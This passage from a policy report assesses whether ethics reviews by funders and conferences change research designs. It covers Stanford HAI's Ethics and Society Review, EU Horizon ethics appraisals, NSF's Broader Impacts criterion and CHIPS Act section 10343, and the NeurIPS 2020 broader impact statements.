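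In the 18 projects that passed without iteration, the panel pointed out a risk that the researchers had left out but didn't require a response, so the researchers may not have acted on it. In many cases the risk may have been too small to justify a delay. The researchers could also have acted on the comments anyway, and 11 of the 20 survey respondents who didn't have to iterate said that the ESR had influenced their design. But they had both written a statement and read the panel's comments, so we can't tell from their answers how much each contributed.

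### The record since the first year

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 submission. After bias, deliberate misuse and worsening inequality, the most common risks were:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
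| Leaving affected communities out of design and use | 26% |
| Errors by users | 23% |

Errors seem to have become a more common concern. In the first year, 2 of the 35 seed-grant statements discussed errors by a tool or its user, and panellists raised them as a new issue in 4 proposals, so they came up in at most 17% of proposals. The ESR's leaders have since changed their categories, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with later ones. Part of the increase may come from the template, which now includes a question about what could go wrong if a tool malfunctions. It may also reflect the kinds of projects proposed, such as AI tools for diagnosing cancer or adapting lessons to individual students, where a mistake can do direct harm.

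These figures count only the risks that people named. The ESR's staff also record the mitigations in each proposal, but the submission doesn't report how often teams promised to change a design or how often they actually changed one.

The submission describes one project in which the researchers did much more than state good intentions. To guard against misuse of their toxicity-prediction algorithm, they first offered to publicise its proper uses and set up some monitoring. When the panel pressed for more, they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. The submission cites a 2022 article by Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for this. The team then voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help, and the ESR began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in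 biomedicine.

This is probably the most impressive documented consequence of the ESR, and part of it is public. But the ESR's leaders picked the example for a document urging a federal agency to adopt something similar. They also don't say whether the researchers changed the algorithm or limited who could use it. They mostly describe a contribution to policy, which may be the right response to a danger that one laboratory can't remove.

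The Stanford Daily reports that the ESR has also received ad hoc requests to review projects outside the formal grant process. Some researchers evidently value the advice enough to ask for it when they don't have to, though they are the ones most likely to have already worried about the ethics of their work.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a check on whether teams kept their commitments. In a 2025 editorial, Waeiss and colleagues describe the ESR's aims and the difficulty of expanding it but offer no results. They also criticise the IRB system because there is still no strong evidence that complying with it protects participants. The same objection applies to the ESR, though it has had only a few years to gather evidence, compared with decades for IRBs.

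Stanford HAI still relies on the process, and its 2026 call for seed grants lists the ESR's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

A basic check of whether researchers kept their commitments would not be very hard. Many of the projects from the first years should have published results by now. Someone with access to the statements and the written replies could list each commitment and look for it in the papers, much as *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) follows papers with ethics flags across resubmissions. Tests on diverse groups should be easy to find. A promise to consult experts would be harder to verify and might take a phone call. Ideally, the person checking would have had no part in running the ESR.

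HAI's rejected applicants could provide a rough comparison group. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that HAI funded 29 of 272 applicant teams in April 2026. The rejected teams also wrote ethics statements, but they got no comments from the panel, and some will carry out their projects with other money. If they keep their promises about as often as the funded teams do, the panel's comments and its power to withhold funding probably do little to make teams keep their promises. The two groups would differ in other ways, since HAI presumably chose the stronger proposals. The comparison also couldn't show whether writing a statement has any effect, since both groups wrote one.

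## The European Union's ethics self-assessment: what applicants miss

Everyone who applies to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, fills in an ethics form. Independent experts then read the proposals that the EU wants to fund and list the ethics issues they find. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, this process made it possible to compare the issues that applicants and experts identified in thousands of projects, while the Stanford study covered only 35. The comparison is less informative about societal risk than its size suggests, because most of the form concerns other things.

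### Fifty-one questions

The European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE EIC TRANSITION)* (2024) is a sample of what applicants see online. Its ethics issues table has 51 yes-or-no questions:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Human embryos and embryonic stem cells | 6 |
| Human participants | 13 |
| Other human cells or tissues | 6 |
| Personal data | 8 |
| Animals | 6 |
| Non-EU countries | 7 |
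| Environment, health and safety | 3 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

The first five categories account for 39 of the 51 questions. An applicant who works with animals must say whether the animals are vertebrates, primates, genetically modified, cloned or endangered. Only two questions, both under environment, health and safety, mention harm that might come from using the results. The Commission's guidance on that category deals mainly with chemicals, radioactive material and fieldwork, so a software team might well answer "no" to both.

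The table does not cover military use. Instead, applicants tick a declaration that their project is purely civil and that they will follow the rules on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Horizon 2020 treated civil focus and dual use as ethics categories. According to the European Commission's *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021), a set of slides introducing the new rules, scientific evaluators now check the civil focus, and nobody checks the dual-use declaration further.

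Applicants report possible misuse by criminals, terrorists or weapons makers in a separate security table. There is no separate question for other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance that curtails civil liberties, so applicants have to think of these themselves and raise them under a heading such as personal data or AI.

Applicants who answer "yes" to an ethics question must also write a self-assessment. It has two sections of up to 5,000 characters each, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). The first covers the project's objectives, methods and potential impact, and the form mentions stigmatisation, environmental damage and misuse there. The second covers compliance with ethical principles and the law. Applicants therefore have space to discuss societal risk, but the guide mostly advises them to fill the first section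 with consent procedures, participant selection and data protection. Its example of reducing a negative impact is the proper disposal of hazardous waste.

### What a "yes" to AI involves

AI became a category of its own in 2021. The form asks only whether the project develops, deploys or uses AI systems, but the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) adds four questions for Horizon Europe applicants:

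- Could the system stigmatise or discriminate against people?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making?
- Could it harm society or the environment, "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses"?
- Does it raise any other issue, for example by deceiving people or encouraging addiction?

Applicants who answer "yes" to the question about harm to society must justify the need for the technology, assess its risks and describe mitigations for every stage, including after deployment. Serious cases call for a human rights or algorithmic impact assessment. Stanford's prompt is similar, but Stanford does not ask researchers to justify building the technology in the first place.

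The guide also suggests changes to research design, such as using dummy data or publishing only part of the results to guard against misuse. However, applicants who can't yet identify the risks of their AI system may instead describe a procedure for finding them later, or explain why they don't need one. That is reasonable for early research, but a team in a hurry could use it to put off thinking about risks until after it gets the grant.

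*Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a presentation on the current rules, still refers applicants to this guide. The guide describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal, although the EU adopted it in 2024.

### From the form to the grant

Suppose the student-retention team applies. It answers "yes" to the questions on personal data and AI, and writes that the system might neglect the students most likely to drop out. If the proposal's scientific score puts it on the shortlist, two ethics experts screen it. The European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of training slides for these experts, tells them to read the full proposal, list every ethics issue and decide whether any is serious or complex. Its AI examples include social scoring and systems that could significantly harm the labour market or people's educational choices. An American IRB would have to leave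 such long-range effects out of its review.

If the experts find nothing serious, they clear the proposal, and the team deals with the issues itself under national and European law. The experts can require the team to appoint an independent ethics advisor, or recommend a check during the project. But according to the training slides, they should not add comments or recommendations to the report on a cleared proposal, with a few exceptions. The team would get confirmation that AI is an issue in its project, but probably no advice on how to stop the system neglecting students.

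If a proposal raises a serious or complex issue, at least four experts carry out an ethics assessment before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can clear the proposal, ask for more information, or clear it on condition that the team meets "ethics requirements". Applicants have good reason to avoid this stage, because it can delay the grant beyond the usual eight-month limit. It can also end in rejection, though only after a second assessment.

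Whatever the route, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement. Under its May 2025 programme guide, the European Commission can cut or terminate a grant in severe cases. On paper, this makes an EU team's promises more binding than a Stanford team's.

### Issues that applicants left out

By contrast, under Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, experts could set requirements at the screening stage. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, used the resulting records from two of its most competitive programmes: the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which pay for individual fellowships and doctoral training networks, and the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers' more adventurous projects.

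Between 2016 and 2019 (2017 and 2019 for the ERC), 8,482 proposals reached the main funding lists. Experts attached conditions to 4,936 of them, or 58%. The other 3,546 either raised no ethics issues or dealt with them well enough. (The paper's abstract gives 3,546 as the number with conditions, but the counts in the body show that it is the number without.)

In the 4,936 proposals with conditions, applicants named 8,002 issues and experts named 18,283, or 2.3 times as many. The experts' median was higher in every scheme:

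| Scheme | Proposals with conditions | Median issues, applicants | Median issues, experts | Median requirements | Requirements due after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fellowships | 3,054 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 99.4% |
| Training networks | 417 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 99.5% |
| ERC grants | 1,465 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 26.0% |

In both Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, at least a quarter of these applicants named no ethics issues. Applicants' medians did not improve over the period, and Buljan and colleagues found no difference between countries with strong and weak research records.

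The gaps were widest for work involving non-EU countries and for environment, health and safety. Applicants did better on human participants, human cells, personal data and animals. Buljan and colleagues suggest that researchers see the neglected categories as matters of permits and legal documents, not as "true" ethics. Dual use and misuse rarely appeared on either list, and applicants tended to miss these too.

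The relative gap was largest in physical sciences and engineering, the domain that includes computing. Applicants there named 1,367 issues and experts named 4,576, more than three times as many. In the life sciences and in the social sciences and humanities, experts named about twice as many as applicants. According to Buljan and colleagues, engineers may not realise that testing a prototype or software on people raises ethics issues. The mix of issues could also explain part of the gap, because engineering and physical science proposals mostly raised the two kinds of issue that applicants in general were worst at spotting.

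Horizon 2020 had no AI category, so these results don't measure whether computing researchers overlook the societal risks of AI. Stanford's panellists also found risks that researchers had left out, but they were looking for harm to society, while the EU's experts were often looking for a missing export permit or safety procedure.

### How much did applicants really overlook?

Buljan and colleagues had the counts but not the proposals, so they treated the experts' lists as correct. Experts may have been overcautious, since marking an extra issue had little downside for them. Applicants had the opposite incentive, because Horizon 2020 required an ethics annex only from those who declared an issue. Some may have known about an issue and hoped it was too minor to mention. The totals can also exaggerate the number of separate oversights, because a category can contain several issues. For example,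 a team that forgets to declare its work in Brazil may miss questions about both activities abroad and exporting material.

The choice of proposals matters more. Experts set conditions when they thought applicants had not dealt with an issue properly, so a study of conditional clearances selects the applicants who did worst. Buljan and colleagues left out the 3,546 other proposals because they assumed applicants and experts agreed on those. If each of those applicants had named two issues and the experts had named the same two, the experts' overall total would have been 1.7 times the applicants', not 2.3. The figure of two is hypothetical, but any actual agreement on issues in those proposals would lower the ratio.

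In *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021) pooled data on proposals from the whole of Horizon 2020, not just those with conditional clearance. They found only "slight differences" between applicants' and reviewers' awareness of ethical issues. The two papers are compatible if most applicants do reasonably well and a large minority do badly, although the 58% with conditions were a majority in the schemes that Buljan and colleagues studied.

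Other exclusions could bias the result in the opposite direction. The data leave out all proposals that failed on scientific grounds, as well as Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals that went on to a full ethics assessment, which were presumably among the hardest cases. Buljan and colleagues are probably right that many applicants need more help, but the finding that experts identify twice as many issues applies only to projects in which experts found something to correct.

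### Design change or paperwork?

The experts set 31,720 requirements for the 4,936 projects. Applicants had to meet some of them by rewriting the ethics section of the project description before signing the grant agreement. They met the rest during the project by submitting documents called ethics deliverables.

Buljan and colleagues did not analyse the wording of the requirements, so their study doesn't show how many changed the research. The European Commission's 2021 slides give a few examples. Two require only paperwork, namely a statement of where a study's embryos came from and a declaration that the project complies with national data law. A third requires applicants to justify using primates. A team could do this without changing the study, but might have to use other animals if it couldn't find a good justification. The requirement most likely to change a study's design is for applicants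 to clarify whether vulnerable people will take part and to write measures to protect them into the grant agreement. Even then, the team may have already planned those measures and not mentioned them.

Most of the documentary evidence suggests that ethics requirements mainly concern forms and approvals. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, a paper on what funders can do about AI ethics, describes the Horizon 2020 table as "essentially a checklist of actions and list of required documentation". However, the slides list "change a methodology" as a possible requirement, and the current programme guide has a similar item.

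A request for a document can still change a study's design indirectly. If a team has to submit a hospital ethics committee's approval, the committee may first insist on a smaller dose or a different way of recruiting patients. The EU's records would show only the approval. These changes would mostly protect participants or animals, since their protection is what such committees review.

The deadlines for meeting the requirements varied by funding scheme. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, over 99% of requirements fell due after the grant was signed, compared with 26% in ERC grants. When deadlines fell after signing, fellows typically had until the third month of the project, and training networks and ERC teams had until the twelfth. A late deadline makes sense when a local committee needs a final protocol before it will give approval, but less so for a basic question about the design,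 which a team may have settled well before month 12. Buljan and colleagues don't know why the schemes differed, but suggest that how each organised its reviews may explain it. They have no evidence on whether either approach worked better.

Experts asked for an ethics check during the project in only 369 of the 4,936 cases, about 7%. The other teams still had to submit any required deliverables, but these can show that a consent form exists without showing how the researchers used it.

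The ERC's early deadlines produced formal descriptions of a project from before and after the experts intervened, which Stanford's records mostly lack. Someone with access to both versions could count how often the methods changed and how often only the ethics section did. That count would measure observed change, at least in the plans, on a scale no American university could match. The proposals are confidential, but the Commission could make the comparison itself or let outside researchers do it under a confidentiality agreement.

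A study of whether ethics requirements change research would have to use projects from before Horizon Europe, because only the few proposals that go to a full assessment can now receive detailed requirements. The Commission calls this approach "trust-based". Researchers will have less paperwork to file, but experts who notice an ordinary risk that the applicants missed can no longer require a specific change to the project at the screening stage.

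## The US National Science Foundation: statements of benefit, and a law requiring statements of risk

The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a quarter of the federal money that US universities receive for basic research. Since 1997 it has asked applicants how their work will benefit society. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to make applicants address ethical and societal considerations too, and gave it two years to change its instructions. As of late 2026, NSF's general instructions still don't ask applicants to do this.

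### A criterion about benefits

NSF judges proposals by two criteria. Intellectual Merit is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and Broader Impacts is its potential to benefit society. In *Chapter II: Proposal Preparation Instructions*, NSF tells applicants to cover Broader Impacts in a one-page summary and again under a separate heading in the project description, which can be up to 15 pages long. The benefits NSF suggests include better science teaching, partnerships with industry, national security and improved wellbeing.

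These benefits can come from the research itself or from activities that accompany it. The student-retention team could write that its research will help more students finish their courses, and could add a summer workshop for teachers. Both would answer the prompt without leading the team to ask which students its system might neglect.

The instructions do cover a few specific risks. Universities must certify that they follow federal policy on life-sciences research that others could misuse, and applicants tick a box if their project may affect Tribal Nations. Most computing projects would meet both requirements without anyone having to think about surveillance or bias.

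*Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, is by David Guston, who directed an NSF-funded centre on nanotechnology and society. He cites the philosopher Adam Briggle, who argued that the Broader Impacts criterion treats all impacts as positive, although innovation always produces losers as well as winners. Briggle called the criterion a "sleight of hand" because it seems to threaten scientists with accountability to society but leaves science unchanged. According to Guston, Congress redefined the criterion in 2010 out of general disappointment with its performance, but the new definition was another list of benefits.

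Most NSF staff give Broader Impacts less weight than scientific quality, which NSF calls Intellectual Merit. In a survey reported by the National Science Board (2025), which approves the criteria, 61% of staff put more weight on Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% put more weight on Broader Impacts. While 96% thought it was clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, only 53% said the same of Broader Impacts. The samples were small, at 204 and 232 people according to the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). The survey left out the outside scientists who review proposals, but staff make the funding recommendations. If about half of them are unsure how to assess a statement of benefits after almost thirty years, they will probably find a statement of risks at least as hard to judge.

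NSF has only partial information about whether researchers carry out the activities they promise. Applicants who have held an NSF grant in the past five years must describe its results, with a separate heading for Broader Impacts. This gives researchers some reason to keep their promises, but they report on their own work, and those with several past grants need to cover only the most relevant one. The Board says NSF should improve its tracking of outcomes by using "consistent metrics", which suggests that nobody can currently compare promises with outcomes across grants.

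The Board also wants to rename the criterion "Societal Benefits". That name would describe what applicants write more accurately, but it would make the criterion a less natural place to discuss harm, since impacts, unlike benefits, can be bad.

### What section 10343 requires

Section 10343 of the act, now part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, begins with the view that some risks of emerging research may be apparent "as early as the basic research stage". It then requires NSF's director to revise the proposal instructions so that proposals include ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". The director must evaluate these considerations before making an award, taking account of any relevant comments from peer reviewers.

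The wording is much looser about what applicants write. They "may include, as appropriate":

- any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", including products that could cause significant harm, whether or not anyone intends it, or else an assertion that no such implications are apparent;
- how technical or social solutions could mitigate the risks, with a plan to carry them out where appropriate;
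- how partnerships could reduce harm and increase benefits.

Guston quotes the act as affirming that these considerations "shall factor into award decisions", but only "as deemed necessary by the Director". A director who never thought it necessary could therefore fund the same projects as before.

| | Broader Impacts | Section 10343 | Stanford's ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to society | Not requested | Applicants may describe those they can readily foresee | Applicants must describe them |
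| Answering "none" | Does not arise | Expressly allowed | Not offered |
| Mitigation | Not requested | Possible solutions, with a plan "as appropriate" | A specific design decision |
| Effect on funding | One of two main criteria | Left to the director | The grant waits for the panel |

The row on mitigation matters most for whether research changes. Under Stanford's prompt, the student-retention team has to say what it will do differently, such as testing the system on different groups. Under section 10343, it could write that schools should train their staff to use the system carefully, which is a "social solution" to the risk that other people would have to carry out. The partnerships clause is closer to a design change, because it concerns who takes part in the research, but it too is optional.

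Representative Haley Stevens, who helped to pass the act, defends this light touch in *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, a set of replies to Guston in the same magazine. She says it fits an American tradition of scientific self-governance, in which Congress trusts researchers to find their own solutions. She suggests that those who lack the knowledge to consider the risks might turn to professional ethicists or to guidelines in their field. That seems reasonable for researchers who want to do this work, but the others can choose the assertion instead.

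### What the option to assert no risk allows

An applicant can meet the description in the act by writing that "no readily foreseeable potential ethical, social, safety, or security implications are apparent". There is a good case for allowing this, because NSF funds pure mathematics and the study of distant galaxies, and making those researchers invent a harm would waste their time and teach them that the exercise is a formality. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024), NSF expected to evaluate over 46,500 proposals in fiscal year 2024, so even one unnecessary paragraph in each would add up to a lot of writing.

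The assertion covers only apparent risks, and people who haven't looked for risks will notice fewer of them. A team could spend two minutes on the question, notice none and sign the sentence in good faith. It would then have no risks to mitigate, so the rest of the list would no longer apply. At Stanford, where applicants had to write roughly a page, panellists still named further risks for most of the seed-grant proposals.

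The phrase "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" narrows the question further. Guston argues that the idea of risk works for specific dangers, such as those to human health, but is "notoriously inadequate" for social effects and for the ways technologies interact. A chemist can estimate a toxic dose, but the student-retention team can't quantify the effect on a town when its schools give up on the weakest students, and might conclude that it needn't mention this. The act requires NSF to consult on guidance about what counts as a readily foreseeable risk, and much of what researchers disclose would depend on that guidance.

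NSF could model a stricter requirement for risk statements on its existing rule for data management plans. Applicants may state that they need no detailed plan for managing data, but NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) requires "a clear justification" with the statement. Under the same rule for risks, a mathematician who claimed there were none would have to add one sentence. A team building a system to rank students would struggle to justify that claim, and might start thinking about the risks instead. Reviewers could also challenge the applicant's reasoning, which a bare assertion leaves out.

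### Who should judge the answers?

The two-year deadline passed on 9 August 2024. Eighteen days later, on 27 August, NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to ask how it should meet the requirement. NSF's letter to researchers listed seven questions, including which research could seriously harm the public, how to encourage teams to consider risks in their designs, and what problems changing merit review might cause. NSF first gave people until 15 November to reply, then extended the deadline to 13 December.

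Respondents disagreed most sharply about peer review. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, wanted the new considerations handled through a uniform process outside merit review. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) explains that NSF picks panel members for their knowledge of a scientific field, and that they may not be able to assess ethical or security concerns.

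In its comments, the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024) wanted merit review to play a larger role. It argued that calls for proposals should tell applicants to address ethical, societal and safety considerations explicitly, because applicants who know this from the start will plan for it. It recommended training reviewers to assess broader impacts and including people with suitable expertise on panels. The leaders of Stanford's ESR also replied, citing their experience of a separate review.

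FASEB is probably right about expertise, given how unsure NSF's own staff are about Broader Impacts. But keeping the review separate from merit review, as FASEB proposes, need not weaken the requirement, because Stanford's panel is also separate and can hold up a grant. The proposal is also compatible with AERA's point about timing, since applicants could write the statement at the start and specialists could read it later.

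The number of proposals is a bigger obstacle. NSF could have specialists read statements only from the applicants it intends to fund, as Stanford does, and the act requires evaluation only before the award. Specialists would still have had to read statements for about 10,800 new research grants in 2024, more than 250 times as many projects as the ESR handled in its first year. To make this workable, NSF would need a way to pick out the projects that deserve a closer look, and those whose applicants said they saw no risk would be the hardest to sort.

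### Is the requirement in force?

The section is still law, but it places the duty on NSF's director, so applicants don't have to discuss risks until NSF changes its instructions.

On 12 December 2024, NSF published a draft of its next proposal guide for comment. The request for information closed a day later, so the draft can't have taken account of all the replies. The table of contents of the draft *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024) has no heading for ethical and societal considerations, although NSF could have put a requirement under a broader heading such as the project description. NSF expected the guide to take effect in October 2025.

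On 8 December 2025, NSF deferred the new guide in its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), because an executive order on grant-making had required the White House budget office to rewrite the government-wide rules on which the guide depends. This explains why there was no new guide, but it doesn't explain why there was no requirement, because the same notice amended the existing guide in 16 places. It also carried out several other sections of the CHIPS and Science Act, on Confucius Institutes, foreign funding and research-security training, but left out section 10343. NSF's notice of January 2026 dealt only with publications and data.

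In June 2026 NSF released another draft under a new name, the *NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance*. According to a presentation on the changes (NSF, 2026), staff built it from the December 2024 draft and hoped to issue it in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarises the main changes for FASEB's members, including immediate public access to papers, more training on research security and export controls, and wider powers to end grants when priorities change. It does not mention statements about societal risk, but it does not cover every change. The guidance was still a draft on 10 September 2026, and NSF had promised another 30 days of public comment before finalising it, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026).

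NSF's own pages therefore also indicate that the requirement is not in force for applicants in general. The guide that took effect in May 2024 still applies, as amended by the two notices, and its required section on society is still about benefits. Individual calls for proposals can add their own instructions, and NSF has run programmes specifically on responsible technology. NSF and its partners have put more than $18 million into projects on the ethical and societal side of emerging technologies. Another part of section 10343 directs NSF to fund similar research, and paying willing specialists to study risks is much easier than asking every applicant about them.

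### Little evidence to build on

NSF had little evidence to guide it. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), which NSF sponsored, came out in the year the act passed. It recommended that funders require computing proposals to address ethical and societal considerations, evaluate those considerations, and ask about them again in project reports. Its committee admitted there was "little if any empirical data" on whether the recommendations would work. The committee had relied on its members' expertise, presentations and a few promising early efforts. It named Stanford's ESR and a review programme at Microsoft as examples for funders to draw on.

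The committee opposed a separate ethics section because researchers would treat it as an add-on. It wanted them to discuss ethics where they describe the work, and to include the necessary experts in the team and the budget. This fits the aim of changing research designs, since a commitment in the methods section is part of the plan. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to compare thousands of commitments with the papers that followed, because they would have to read whole proposals instead of one-page statements.

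The National Academies also worried that honest reporting could hurt careers. A young researcher who tells a programme officer about an unexpected harm might fear losing the next grant, so the committee asked funders to offer guidance without judgement. If funders made the next grant depend on ethics reports, researchers would probably make their reports more reassuring.

Guston recalls that, some time after 2005, NSF required a new research centre on synthetic biology to include a societal component as a condition of funding. The original proposal had none. NSF changed the project's design by making a specific demand of a single large project, and outsiders could in principle confirm the change from the documents. Guston doesn't say whether the biologists did anything differently as a result.

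The committee recommended that funders evaluate the new requirements after about five years and pay for tests of different kinds of ethics review. If NSF had met its deadline, the first evaluation would have been due around 2029. The delay gives NSF the chance to run a better evaluation. It could introduce the requirement in some programmes before others, let applicants in some programmes state without explanation that their research poses no risk, and require a justification in the rest. It could then compare the funded projects with their original plans.

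## NeurIPS 2020: a broader impact statement in every paper

NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full papers in 2020, and its organisers wanted each paper to discuss the effects of its research on society. They announced the rule in February and papers were due on 5 June, so many authors must have heard about it when their research was well under way.

### What authors had to write

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering both "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". It added that they should "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes".

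The organisers referred authors to Hecht and colleagues' 2018 proposal for guidance. Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to support their claims with references, but NeurIPS didn't ask for references or for what authors had done about a harm. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) offered opening phrases for describing benefits, negative consequences and the results of a system failure, but none for mitigations. The student-retention team could therefore write that its system might neglect the students most likely to drop out without saying what it had done about that risk, whereas Stanford would require it to add a design decision.

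Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general to have a particular use, could write that the discussion was not applicable. NeurIPS supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" for theoretical papers.

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) told reviewers to mark whether a paper had addressed broader impact adequately, with "yes", "no" or "only partially", but they could not reject a paper solely because of its impact section. The section didn't count towards the eight-page limit, so its length didn't affect the space available for results.

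A separate question on the review form let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns, such as data that reinforce unfair bias, and NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the programme chairs as saying that 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that they make changes, such as thoroughly revising the impact section or removing problematic datasets.

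Removing a dataset changes a study's design, and the conference planned to check the final versions before confirming acceptance. This is the clearest sign that anything at NeurIPS 2020 altered the research itself. But the ethics flag prompted it, and the chairs don't say whether the impact statements helped reviewers notice the problems. It also affected only a few of the 13 papers, out of thousands.

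### What the statements contained

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The dataset contains only the final versions of accepted papers, about a fifth of submissions, so it can't show what rejected authors wrote or how reviewers' comments changed the text.

The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest was just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

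To count the authors who had opted out, Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assumed that longer ones were real attempts. They classed 185 statements, or 10%, as opt-outs. Another reader might have reached a different count, since 74 statements were ambiguous and the team classed 45 of those as opt-outs. Counting none of the ambiguous statements would give 7%, and counting all of them would give 11%.

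The differences between fields were large:

| Main subject of the paper | Papers | Opted out | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Theory and optimisation papers made up about a sixth of the total but roughly two-fifths of the opt-outs. Among applied papers, statements averaged 340 words in natural language processing and 166 in computer vision. Most of that gap comes from the GPT-3 paper, without which the language average falls to 223. The shorter statements in computer vision are still a little surprising, given that the field is behind face recognition.

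Affiliation mattered less. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors, 7% for those with only industry authors and 9% for mixed teams, though the industry figure rests on eight statements. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States and 135 when all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest differing attitudes to ethics as one explanation, but note that everyone had to write in English.

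How many authors discussed harms is less clear, because Ashurst and colleagues didn't count this directly. They searched the statements for synonyms of four words and found synonyms of "positive" in 90%, "negative" in 80%, "strength" in 60% and "limitation" in 37%. The share of authors who named a harm could be higher or lower than 80%, since an author can warn about police surveillance without using any synonym of "negative", or use one when writing about something else. Ashurst and colleagues call the method a crude proxy, but the results suggest that authors dwelt more on benefits than on harms.

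Nanayakkara and colleagues got closer to the content by reading a sample of 300 statements and sorting what they found into themes. Ashurst and colleagues report how often the main concerns came up:

| Concern | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |

Even bias, probably the best-known problem with machine learning, appeared in less than a quarter of the sample. At Stanford, about half of the seed-grant statements discussed unrepresentative data or participants. The categories don't match exactly, and Stanford's projects were probably more applied on average. Stanford's longer prompt and a panel that would read the answers may also have contributed to the difference.

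Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at how specific and certain authors were about consequences, and what those authors recommended for reducing harm. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only briefly. Others described effects on their technical field but not on society. Some of the mitigations they recommended were for future users or lawmakers to carry out.

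All these figures measure only what researchers wrote. Neither study compared finished papers with earlier plans, so neither can detect whether researchers changed the design of their projects.

The GPT-3 paper shows how hard it is to tell from an impact statement whether the requirement changed the research. Its impact section discusses misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and the paper names the authors who did the fairness and threat analyses. These analyses added real work to the evaluation. But OpenAI had already delayed the full release of the previous model, GPT-2, in 2019 because it feared misuse, so it might well have done the same analyses even if NeurIPS hadn't required a statement.

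### Less than two hours' work

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the company Element AI, asked researchers how they had approached writing the broader impact statement. Their paper, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, reports the results of an anonymous survey they circulated through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people answered, and 37 of them (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

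Thirty-one of those 37 wrote the statement without help from anyone outside the team. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and almost half did not find it challenging. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 16 of the 37 were confident or very confident that their statement was adequate.

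Some respondents resented the exercise. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another predicted that statements would become "pro forma with time", because authors could draw on the previous year's papers. Supporters said the requirement made researchers reflect, and some valued that reflection more than the statement itself. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements, though examples would also make copying easier.

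The exact percentages don't mean much because the respondents were few and chose to take part. People with strong feelings either way were probably more likely to reply, and Abuhamad and Rheault did not check whether respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general. The main finding is still believable, because authors had little reason to spend longer on a section that could not get their paper rejected. Two hours may also be enough. One Stanford team spent about as long, though it then had to face a panel.

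The survey asked how people wrote the statement, how they thought reviewers treated it and what they felt about the requirement. It did not ask whether anyone had changed their research, so it doesn't provide even self-reports of change like those from Stanford.

### Were the hopes and fears justified?

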